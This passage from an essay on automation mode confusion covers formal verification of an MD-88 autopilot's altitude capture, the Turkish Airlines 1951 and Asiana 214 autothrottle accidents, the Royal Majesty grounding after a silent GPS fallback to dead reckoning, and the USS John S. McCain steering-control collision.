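Rushby also tested a simulated pilot who, unlike the earlier one, can forget. He added an event called "whoops" that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. As expected, Murφ found numerous errors. Rushby then gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot use it to correct his expectation before every action. He also required the two machines to agree only after a pilot action, because that is when the pilot has to predict what his input will do. With these changes, Murφ found no errors.

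That result rests on assumptions that strongly favor the light. The simulated pilot always looks at it and reads it correctly, whereas the pilots in the 747 eye-tracking study often failed to verify even the modes they had selected themselves. The model also treats looking and acting as a single step, which rules out a change between them like the one that occurred while the captain was reaching for the wheel.

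Checking only after actions also doesn't cover a pilot who should act and doesn't. Suppose he believes he armed the capture but never did. If he leaves the controls alone, he has no reason to look at the light, and the aircraft climbs through its target altitude. One of Rushby's additional checks would detect this, because it requires the aircraft to be in ALT HLD when an expected capture ends. Rushby reports that the final design passes this check only when there are no "whoops" events.

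### Leveson's list of confusing designs

An analyst can look for design features that have confused people before, instead of comparing the design with a pilot's expectations. Nancy Leveson and colleagues listed such features in 1997, building on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots. Rodriguez and colleagues name the list's six categories. In the right-hand column of the table, the indirect change to ALT CAP and the confusing interaction between pitch mode and capture come from Leveson and Palmer's analysis. The other entries are judgements based on the details of the incident.

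| Design pattern | What it means | In the MD-88 incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without an explicit command | Yes, the change to ALT CAP |
| Unintended side effect | An action also does something the operator did not anticipate | Yes, turning the wheel cancelled the capture |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar actions do not have similar results | Yes, the same turn was harmless in IAS |
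| Lack of appropriate feedback | The operator does not get the information needed to follow the automation | Largely, since a label just disappeared |
| Ambiguous interface | One display or input can mean different things | Not clearly, since the two windows together identified the state |
| Operator authority limit | The automation restricts what the operator can do | No, but Rushby's blocked ALT button would be one |

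An automated system can give the pilot even less feedback about a mode change than the MD-88 did. Rodriguez and colleagues modelled an airliner's descent, basing it on a pilot's guide for the MD-11 but inventing many of the details. In their model, if the aircraft is still exceeding the speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the flight management system stops the descent and levels off until the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears on a separate screen, but the annunciator does not change, and nothing tells the pilot that the system has entered an overspeed mode. They suggest announcing when the descent stops and restarts. The mode change would still be indirect, but the pilot would be more likely to notice it.

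The list and the mental model are connected, because a side effect is "unintended" only if it differs from what somebody expected. Leveson's group concluded from the altitude-capture study that identifying such errors required both a specification of the software and a simple model of how the user thinks it behaves.

### Larger systems

Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, searched for several of these patterns in a much fuller specification. One target was ROLL, a default mode that the pilot never selects directly and that becomes active when another mode ends. They started with 19 known ways of entering it, and the tools showed that many of these worked only under further conditions. For example, pressing one switch led to ROLL only if nobody pressed the heading switch at the same moment.

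Joshi and colleagues then used the tools to try to prove that no other route existed. The proof failed and revealed two more, for a total of 21. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had missed both.

Researchers disagree about how much such tools add. Rodriguez (2000), in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, argues that human experts will find most of the significant errors in a complex specification, and so values a notation that pilots and engineers can read. Rushby, by contrast, points to the problem that Murφ found in Leveson and Palmer's repair. The ROLL example supports using the tools for completeness, since people are poor at listing every case. But Joshi and colleagues found that interpreting the tools' output often required subject expertise, and they proposed that pilots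 and engineers review the list of routes to decide which were dangerous.

Other researchers have applied the approach to different systems. *Pilot-autopilot interaction*, by Degani and Heymann, compares the machine with the interface, the user's task and the user's model, and treats a mismatch among any of these as a possible cause of trouble. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) examined a specification for a system that drivers use. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, all traceable to three ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that violated at least one of their requirements for keeping the driver informed.

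The size of a model limits what a model checker can do, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. Twenty-five on-off settings allow about 34 million combinations, while 40 allow more than a trillion. Rushby describes tens of millions of states as routine, and some tools handle far more by processing large sets of states together. Numbers such as altitude and speed are harder to handle, so Rushby reduced altitude to "near" and "arrived". Joshi and colleagues also used a theorem prover, which derives results by logical inference and does not depend on the number of states, but it took more effort and skill.

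### The assumed pilot

A run that finds no faults shows only that the description of the system agrees with the description of the pilot. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he offered it as a demonstration of the method. An aircraft manufacturer could solve this problem by basing the description on its own design documents.

Nobody has a comparable document for the pilot's mental model, so Rushby takes a generic one from training material or from a plain expectation, such as that a button should work like a switch. A plausible expectation is enough for his purpose, which is to find designs that invite errors. The method is persuasive when the search finds a disagreement, as it did with the altitude capture, but much less so when it finds nothing, because real pilots may hold other models.

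In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases. For the hardest case, a check against the training manual would therefore have reflected the understanding of only a small minority of pilots.

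Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider people much harder to model than machines or their surroundings, because human behaviour has psychological and social causes that are difficult to formalise. Rushby's model of the pilot leaves out workload and any difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The search for the altitude-capture fault also left out the passage of time, which Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, included by combining exhaustive search with simulations. Leveson's group has moved towards a broader hazard analysis. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapt a method that can cover organisations and safety culture as well as people and software.

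Rushby's analysis also has only one operator. He suggests extending it to a pilot and an air traffic controller who have different models of the same situation. The thesis by Rodriguez describes a flight control computer that accepts commands from both the pilot and another computer. Giving a second pilot his own expectation would add one yes-or-no variable to Rushby's model, giving it at most 32 states. But if the second pilot did not see the first press ALT, even the fully repaired design would break the rule after a single event.

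## Two landing accidents in which the autothrottle changed mode

Rushby's model of the MD-88 covers the autopilot but not the autothrottle, which has its own modes. In two landing accidents, at Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle entered a mode in which it stopped maintaining the selected speed. The pilots' displays correctly showed the new mode for more than a minute, but nobody in either cockpit reacted.

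### How the autopilot and autothrottle divide the work

A pilot can slow an aircraft by reducing engine thrust or by raising the nose, so either the autothrottle or the autopilot can control its speed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains how they share the task. During a climb, the autothrottle sets a fixed thrust, and the autopilot controls speed by making the climb steeper or shallower. During an approach to land, the autopilot has to raise or lower the nose to keep the aircraft on a fixed path down to the runway, so the autothrottle controls speed by varying the thrust.

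A mode change in one system can therefore alter the effect of the other, even if the other's mode stays the same. Suppose the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle while the autopilot is following the path to the runway. Each system is doing what its mode requires, but neither is controlling the speed. The autopilot keeps raising the nose to stop the aircraft from sinking below the path, which slows the aircraft further, until the wings no longer provide enough lift.

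### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

This happened to a Boeing 737-800 arriving at Amsterdam from Istanbul on 25 February 2009. It crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying. He was new to the airline, and the captain was also his instructor. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

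The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot he was using, and the left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still far above the ground. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had reported a fault, but the left one marked its reading as valid. The Dutch Safety Board did not find a single cause for the false reading.

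The pilots knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. A landing gear warning had sounded several times during the descent, and the captain had remarked, "radio altimeter". But they could not have known that the fault affected the autothrottle. Boeing's documentation for pilots linked the right autopilot to the right altimeter and did not mention that the autothrottle used the left one regardless of which pilot was flying. According to the Board, this arrangement came from the original 737, whose design gave priority to the captain's instruments. Aviation Week's *Human Engine Interface* calls it a poor design, since the working altimeter could have prevented the crash.

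Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called *retard flare* and pulls the thrust levers back to idle. The conditions for this include a height below 27 feet, flaps extended by more than 12.5 degrees, and an aircraft that is not holding a selected altitude. The faulty sensor's false reading met the height condition, and the crew had already extended the flaps. The autothrottle stayed out of retard flare only because the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. The crew then selected vertical speed mode to begin the final descent. This ordinary autopilot input ended the altitude hold, and the autothrottle went into retard flare.

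Both annunciators now showed RETARD instead of MCP SPD, the speed-holding mode that normally accompanies vertical speed mode. RETARD was correct but ambiguous, because the 737 also uses it for *retard descend*, a mode that reduces thrust for an ordinary descent. The Dutch transport ministry raised this point in its comments on the Board's draft.

The pilots wanted idle thrust at that moment anyway, because air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was about 170 feet above the normal descent path and had to lose both height and speed. The mistake became visible only gradually.

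| Approximate time after leaving 2,000 feet | What the pilots could see |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The annunciator changes to RETARD |
| 60 seconds | The flaps are set for landing, but the thrust levers stay at idle when thrust should increase |
| 75 seconds | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 85 seconds | The nose rises past its usual angle for an approach |
| 90 seconds | The box around the speed turns amber and flashes |
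| 100 seconds | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, at 107 knots and 460 feet |

For the first 75 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew expected, and only the label showed that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode. The pilots could have detected the problem from the levers only by noticing that the levers were not moving, which the Board considers very difficult.

The crew's failure to notice the low speed in the last 25 seconds is harder to explain. The pilots were completing a landing checklist that they had started late, and even the safety pilot was busy passing on a message to the cabin crew. The captain called out "500 feet" from one side of his display while the other side, at the same eye level, showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed. The Board notes that pilots have to read the number on a modern speed display, whereas they could judge their speed on an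 older dial from the position of the needle. Even so, it does not consider the reason clear.

Turkish Airlines required its pilots to call out mode changes. Some of its 737 pilots told investigators that they did so, while others said they only checked the display silently. The cockpit recording contains no mode-change calls.

When the columns shook, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward within a second. The captain then took control, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle, still in retard flare, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but the levers stayed at idle for about seven more seconds. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled 400 to 450 feet above the ground. Recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately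 after the warning would have saved the flight.

Pushing the levers without disconnecting the autothrottle was a mode error. In the usual approach mode, a pilot can set the levers by hand, but in retard flare they return to idle unless the pilot holds them forward. In Sarter and Woods's study on a 737 trainer, most pilots made the opposite mistake and planned to pull the levers back while the autothrottle would still have been pushing them forward.

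### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777, and the pilot monitoring him was his instructor.

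According to the extract in SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*, the aircraft lined up with the runway 14 nautical miles out, slightly above the ideal path. The crew accepted an instruction to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway, then mismanaged the descent and ended up too high.

To descend faster, the captain selected *flight level change*, a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the mode control panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb, and the autothrottle increased thrust. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. This gave him the lower thrust and steeper descent he wanted, but it also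 turned off automatic speed control, which he had not intended.

The 777's autothrottle can normally activate automatically and add thrust if the aircraft becomes too slow. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that this protection was not available in HOLD mode.

At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, which was what the crew wanted, and the aircraft was close to the right path. The Flight Safety Foundation describes these reassuring indications as deceptive. The speed was falling quickly, the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The speed fell to about 103 knots, and by then the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

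The other pilots did not notice the captain's mode confusion either, although the annunciator highlighted the change for ten seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in abandoning the landing. The first of five contributing factors was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB concluded that this factor made mode error more likely. The other factors were nonstandard communication about the automation, the captain's inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

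The gaps in knowledge extended well beyond this crew. A writer who took part in the investigation reports, in an account published by Informa Markets, that even the instructor who had taught the captain's ground class did not understand how the protection worked in HOLD. The head of 777 training at a large US airline told the writer that pilots in general had not understood it well before the accident. At an event covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigator Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of an autoflight system until they had flown with it for about three months. The pilots estimated that they had learned 42% of what they knew about the system from flying the aircraft rather than in the classroom.

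### What the two displays could not do

| Situation | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What controls speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Varies the angle of climb | Sets a fixed thrust | The autopilot |
| Normal approach | Follows the path to the runway | Varies thrust | The autothrottle |
| Amsterdam | Follows the path to the runway | Holds thrust at idle | Nothing |
| San Francisco | Off, with the captain steering by hand | Leaves the levers at idle | Nothing, unless the captain does it |

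Neither crew deliberately changed the autothrottle's mode. At Amsterdam, a false sensor reading combined with a routine selection to change it, while at San Francisco it changed as a side effect of something the captain did for another purpose. Both cockpits displayed the mode accurately in its usual place, but the pilots were not aware of it. This is consistent with the eye-tracking evidence that pilots often don't read displayed modes. The two accidents refute the claim that displaying a mode is sufficient to make pilots aware of it, though they cannot show how often a display fails.

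A pilot who did read the labels would also have had to interpret them. RETARD stood for two modes, and HOLD did not indicate that the protection against low speed was gone. A captain taught by an instructor with the same gap in his knowledge could have read HOLD and still expected the autothrottle to add thrust when he needed it.

The autothrottle also changed mode while idle thrust was still appropriate. The new mode became dangerous later, when nothing on the annunciator changed. At Amsterdam, the delay was more than a minute. A wrist vibration like the one in Sarter's experiment would have gone off when the mode changed, and a busy pilot could have looked at the levers, found them where he wanted them, and gone back to his checklist. An alert tied to the falling speed would have come when he needed to act.

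The Amsterdam flight offers some evidence for such an alert. The crew did not react to the amber box during the nine seconds it flashed, but the first officer responded to the shaking column within a second. The comparison is imperfect because a stall warning is much more forceful than most alerts and pilots train to react to it immediately, but it suggests that the crew could still respond quickly to a signal they did not have to look for. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective.

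### Blaming the design or the monitoring

Some commentators think that the Amsterdam investigators were too lenient with the crew. Albright, in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, complains that they blamed Boeing's design and treated the pilots "as if they were bystanders to the crash". Lacagnina (2010) opens his summary of the same investigation with the pilots' failure to heed the loss of speed. Albright's description is unfair to the Board, which attributed the stall to a failure to monitor speed and pitch and to an incorrect recovery. It also concluded that the captain should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet set up for it. The Board excused the crew's failure to work out what the altimeter fault would do to the autothrottle, but they did not need to work that out to see that they were too slow.

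A better argument for blaming the monitoring is that the display and the speed indications were good enough for some other crews. The autothrottle had gone into the same mode on two earlier flights of the same aircraft. Business & Commercial Aviation's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020) points out that crews in such cases noticed RETARD and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely.

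Boeing had relied on similar reasoning in 2004, when its safety review board considered two cases in which the autothrottle entered retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. But even a high success rate is not enough if the fault keeps recurring. Boeing listed 12 reports of such activations up to July 2009, and pilots did not report every activation. If, for illustration, crews catch the problem 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of 12 crews will miss it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

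The Dutch Safety Board also questioned how the industry measured the risk. The industry divided the number of faults by total flight hours, which made the faults look very rare, but this fault could trigger retard flare only during the approach, a small part of each flight. On the accident aircraft, false altimeter heights had occurred 148 times in 1,143 flights.

In 2004, Boeing warned crews in a maintenance and dispatch guide not to use the associated autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order before departure. The Amsterdam crew had no reason to consult the guide, because the altimeter had shown no fault before the flight. Boeing rejected the Board's suggestion of a similar in-flight procedure, arguing that a checklist must start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this failure set off no altimeter alert. This is a reasonable objection to a checklist,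 but the Board thought Boeing could still have told pilots about the problem in a bulletin.

Since 2006, new 737s had come with software that compared the two altimeters and allowed retard flare only if they agreed to within 20 feet. No regulator made it mandatory, and it could not run on the older type of autothrottle fitted to about 1,200 aircraft, including the one that crashed. Turkish Airlines flew aircraft with both types of autothrottle, so the same altimeter fault could have different effects on aircraft that its pilots regarded as identical. In later tests, the new software did not always prevent unwanted retard flare.

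After the accident, Boeing advised crews to monitor their flight instruments and the annunciator carefully, and the European regulator repeated this advice. Boeing also began studying whether the older autothrottle could compare altimeters. The US regulator issued training guidance on false altimeter readings, and Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its recurrent training.

Dekker (2023), in *Human Factors Report*, has a chapter on the Amsterdam accident that covers automation training and "buggy mental models", or faulty ideas of how a system works. This idea helps connect the two explanations because people monitor what they expect to change. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to keep checking it.

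Culture is another proposed explanation. Yortsos, Meshkati and Chow (2014), in *Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, consider it alongside mode confusion, and Business & Commercial Aviation points to a reluctance among South Korean crews to challenge the senior pilot. Such reluctance could stop a pilot who has noticed a mode from telling another pilot, but it explains little if nobody has noticed the mode. The Dutch investigators looked into the Turkish pilots' use of "Hocam", a form of address close to "master", and found that colleagues at the airline commonly used it with each other. They saw no convincing evidence that anyone had stayed silent because of rank, but they did find that the crew had discussed the warnings too little.

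After the San Francisco accident, the NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the US regulator, four to Asiana and two to Boeing. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had relied too much on automation they did not fully understand, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported. In the agency's press release, reposted by A Life Aloft (2014), he also said that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties".

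The evidence supports both demands. Either crew could have prevented its accident by watching the speed, and pilots have to do that whatever the annunciator shows. But Boeing had already counted on monitoring as the defence in 2004, and telling pilots to monitor more carefully leaves the next distracted crew exposed to the same problem. Publicity does not reliably solve the problem either. According to the Informa Markets account, a United Airlines 777 captain was asked four years after the San Francisco crash whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD with the thrust at idle, and he or she got the answer wrong.

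## Two ship accidents: Royal Majesty and USS John S. McCain

At Amsterdam, the faulty altimeter marked its false reading as valid, and the autothrottle used it. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995, the satellite receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check the mark. On the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in 2017, the steering equipment worked throughout, but control of it moved from one sailor's station to another's without anyone realising. Ten people died in the collision that followed.

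### A receiver that lost its satellites

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a GPS receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came apart at a connector. The signal returned briefly, but from about 13:12 the receiver had no satellite data for the rest of the voyage.

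The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver switched by itself to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, had configured the receiver to do this whenever it lost the satellite signal. Dead reckoning was in effect an armed mode, although nobody on the bridge had selected it.

Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current pushing a ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the *Royal Majesty* west, and after about 33 hours of dead reckoning the ship ran aground 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The drift averaged about half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about eight nautical miles in a day. The wind also pushed directly against the ship's tall superstructure.

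### Why the autopilot kept using the position

The receiver produced four signals when it changed mode.

| Signal | Why it had no effect |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second in total, like a wristwatch alarm | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer sat |
| The letters SOL and DR on a display three inches high | The letters were small, and the position looked the same as one from satellites |
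| An electrical switch for an external alarm | The installer had not connected an alarm |
| A change from "valid" to "invalid" in the data going to the autopilot | The autopilot's software did not check it |

SOL meant that the receiver could not calculate a position from satellites, and DR stood for dead reckoning. The watch officers knew both abbreviations but said they had not seen them on this voyage. They had copied positions from the receiver onto a chart every hour, so they apparently read the numbers without noticing the letters. The NTSB suggests that they had learned to pay little attention to the letters because they had often seen them during brief losses of signal.

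The last signal failed because two manufacturers made different assumptions. Data passed between the devices in a standard format, NMEA 0183, in which a code identifies the type of device sending a message. Raytheon, which made the receiver, gave it the code for a GPS unit in both modes, because the standard's list of modes for a combined receiver did not include dead reckoning. Raytheon relied on the valid/invalid marker to distinguish the two modes. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a device with the GPS code would send only satellite positions. It expected a receiver that had no satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position.

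Any of these would have alerted the crew. If the receiver had stopped transmitting, the autopilot would have switched to its own estimate of the position and highlighted the change on all its displays. If the position had stopped changing, an alarm would have sounded. Tests at Raytheon after the accident showed that, without speed and heading data, the receiver kept sending its last position unchanged. A receiver with no dead-reckoning mode would therefore probably have set off the alarm soon after the ship left Bermuda. Dead reckoning instead kept producing plausible, changing positions, so the autopilot could not detect the failure.

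This is a *silent fallback*, in which a component switches to a less reliable mode and keeps sending normal-looking output to its neighbour. An online AI service can do something similar if it substitutes a different model without telling the user. On the *Royal Majesty*, the autopilot handled every position as a satellite position, and the officers were equally mistaken about the receiver's mode. New positions kept arriving, so the autopilot's information was not stale in the usual sense, but the positions were misleadingly labelled. In their analysis of the accident's causes, Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) put "data" in quotation marks when they describe what the autopilot was following.

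Rushby's method for the MD-88 could represent this fault if the autopilot took the place of the pilot. The autopilot would have to treat a position as satellite-based only when the receiver is in satellite mode, and the loss of the antenna alone breaks this rule. To find the fault this way, someone would still have had to describe both devices together, and STN Atlas says that nobody told it the receiver could switch to dead reckoning. It had heard only that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would serve as a backup.

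The NTSB criticised the standard and both manufacturers, and was particularly clear that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot check the marker. STN Atlas argued that the standard called for blank fields when a GPS receiver had no satellite position. Its equipment also read an older message type than the later version of the standard recommended. However, STN Atlas claimed compatibility with a standard that included the marker, and checking the marker would have been a small precaution. Raytheon could also have made the mode change easier to recognise by using the later version's message type for dead-reckoned positions.

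### Checks that relied on the same instruments

The ship had many ways of checking its position, but several relied on the same receiver.

| Check | Source of the information | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | GPS receiver | The officers copied the receiver's error |
| Map on the radar screen | GPS receiver | It showed the ship on its intended track |
| Off-track alarm | GPS receiver | It compared the track with the wrong position |
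| Position-fix alarm | GPS receiver and the autopilot's own dead reckoning | Both used the same compass and speed log |
| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | The officers did not make a proper comparison |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Its setting was 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Buoys and lights | Radar and the crew's eyes | The officers misidentified or disregarded them |

The position-fix alarm came closest to an automatic check of the GPS. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the receiver's position. This worked if the satellite position suddenly jumped. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations started from the same place, used the same speed and heading, and left out the same sideways drift. They agreed almost exactly, so the alarm would not have sounded however far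 the ship drifted.

The officers had reason to associate this alarm with bad GPS data. During earlier interruptions, which they called "chopping", the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. This time the map moved smoothly and no alarm sounded. The NTSB suggests that the crew relied on the alarm, which was the backup warning, instead of checking the primary one, the letters on the receiver.

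STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly, and it proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The position-fix alarm already automated some of it, but such supervision needs a source of information that the same fault does not affect.

The Royal Majesty's Loran-C, which was independent of GPS, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about one mile to the southeast. If the drift was steady, the ship was by then about 14 miles west of its track. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

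The autopilot received both positions but used only the one the crew had selected, and it could not compare them. An alarm that compared them would have needed a fairly wide limit, because the two systems normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda. With a limit of two miles, a steady drift of half a knot would have set it off after roughly four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

### The approach to Nantucket

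The crew also missed evidence outside the ship. At about 18:45 on 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. When the master asked about the entrance buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it but did not mention that he had not seen it.

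The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light and several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes are normally too far away to see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and the island would have appeared if he had set it to 12.

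Two fishing boats also noticed that a cruise ship was in the wrong place and tried to call it by radio at 20:42. They did not convey any urgency in English, and the position they gave was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

Lookouts later reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows, and the second officer again took no action. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly and he switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

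The depth alarm might have prevented the grounding. The crew normally set it to 0 metres in port to stop it sounding continuously, and nobody had changed it back. The NTSB estimated that, at the usual setting of 3 metres, the alarm could have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

These failures suggest that the equipment was not solely to blame. Reporting the missing buoy would have given the master a reason to investigate. But the wrong position on the map also explains much of what the officers did. Because of it, the chief officer believed he had found the right buoy, and the second officer believed the radar had merely failed to detect the missing one. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". It concluded that proper watchkeeping could have prevented the grounding, and that a better integrated system probably would have too.

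The officers had also received little preparation for this kind of fault. The second officer's three weeks of training on board covered many other duties as well as the automated bridge. Majesty Cruise Line had not bought the classroom and simulator training that STN Atlas offered, and no international rule required it.

The NTSB recommended a standard message that identifies dead-reckoned positions, alarms that continue until someone silences them, and systems that compare independent receivers. It also recommended analyzing how each complete installation, including equipment from other manufacturers, could fail. By the time the NTSB adopted its report in April 1997, STN Atlas had begun programming its equipment to a newer version of the data standard. It was also taking steps to ensure that nobody connected its system to a receiver capable of dead reckoning. Removing the receiver's fallback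 gives up a useful position estimate during a short interruption, but the autopilot already had its own dead-reckoning mode and displayed it clearly.

### Who had the steering on the John S. McCain

The *John S. McCain* entered the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. A helmsman on the bridge controlled both the rudder and the throttles. A second console beside him, the lee helm, could take over either or both. Sailors could also steer from aft steering, a station at the back of the ship.

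On the USS John S. McCain, the mode that mattered was which station controlled the rudder. Turning the wheel at the helm steered the ship only when the helm had control. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), transferring control normally required two people. The ship was operating in *backup manual*, a steering mode that removed this requirement. The crew commonly used this mode, contrary to written guidance.

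Paradies (2017) quotes the Navy's explanation that in backup manual mode "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations". Another station could therefore accept control at any time without the helmsman offering it, which is a *unilateral transfer*. A single mistake at the receiving station could cause one accidentally.

### Five minutes before the collision

The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* traces the sequence to an order meant to make the helmsman's job easier. The table combines its account with times from Professional Mariner, which quotes the NTSB.

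| Time | Event | Station controlling the rudder |
|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | The commanding officer sees that the helmsman is struggling to steer and adjust speed, and orders the lee helmsman to take the throttles | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm by mistake | Lee helm |
| Soon afterwards | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, and the commanding officer orders the ship to slow to 10 knots | Lee helm |
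| About 05:23 | Aft steering takes control and the rudder swings hard left, with several transfers in 26 seconds | Changes repeatedly |
| 05:24 | The ship collides with the tanker *Alnic MC* | Aft steering |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter the current. When his wheel stopped having any effect, the lee helmsman controlled the rudder but did not know it, so nobody made this correction and the ship began turning slowly to the left. As with speed in the two aircraft accidents, each person could assume that someone or something else was responsible for steering.

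The throttles then made the ship turn faster. They could work ganged, so that both propellers responded together, or separately, and during the transfer they had become separate. When ordered to slow down, the lee helmsman pulled back the port throttle, which would have slowed both propellers if the throttles had been ganged. This was a mode error in the strict sense. The port shaft slowed to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard shaft was still turning at 87, which pushed the ship further to the left.

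When the sailor in aft steering took control, his station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, and the rudder moved to match. This changed the ship's course before he had decided where to steer. The Diplomat (2017) counts five shifts of steering control in about two minutes. Each attempt to recover the steering could leave someone else with outdated knowledge of who had control.

Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that flooded in less than a minute, and 48 others were injured. The steering had never failed. The Diplomat points out that the helmsman could have taken control back at his wheel, but no one on the bridge realised this or thought to check. He could have done so through the same kind of unilateral transfer that had moved the steering away from his station.

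The crew had a simpler way to recover. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints the agency's finding that pressing an emergency override button on the ship's control console would have restored control of the steering and probably avoided the collision. The crew could have used the button without knowing which station had control or how control had moved, but they needed to know what the button did and think of using it.

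People outside the destroyer were also unaware of the problem. Its crew did not announce a loss of steering by radio, although the commanding officer's standing orders required it. The tanker's bridge team saw the destroyer turn but assumed it would pass safely ahead, according to Singapore's Ministry of Transport. The ships collided within three minutes of the turn. The NTSB concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid it.

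### Design, training and fatigue

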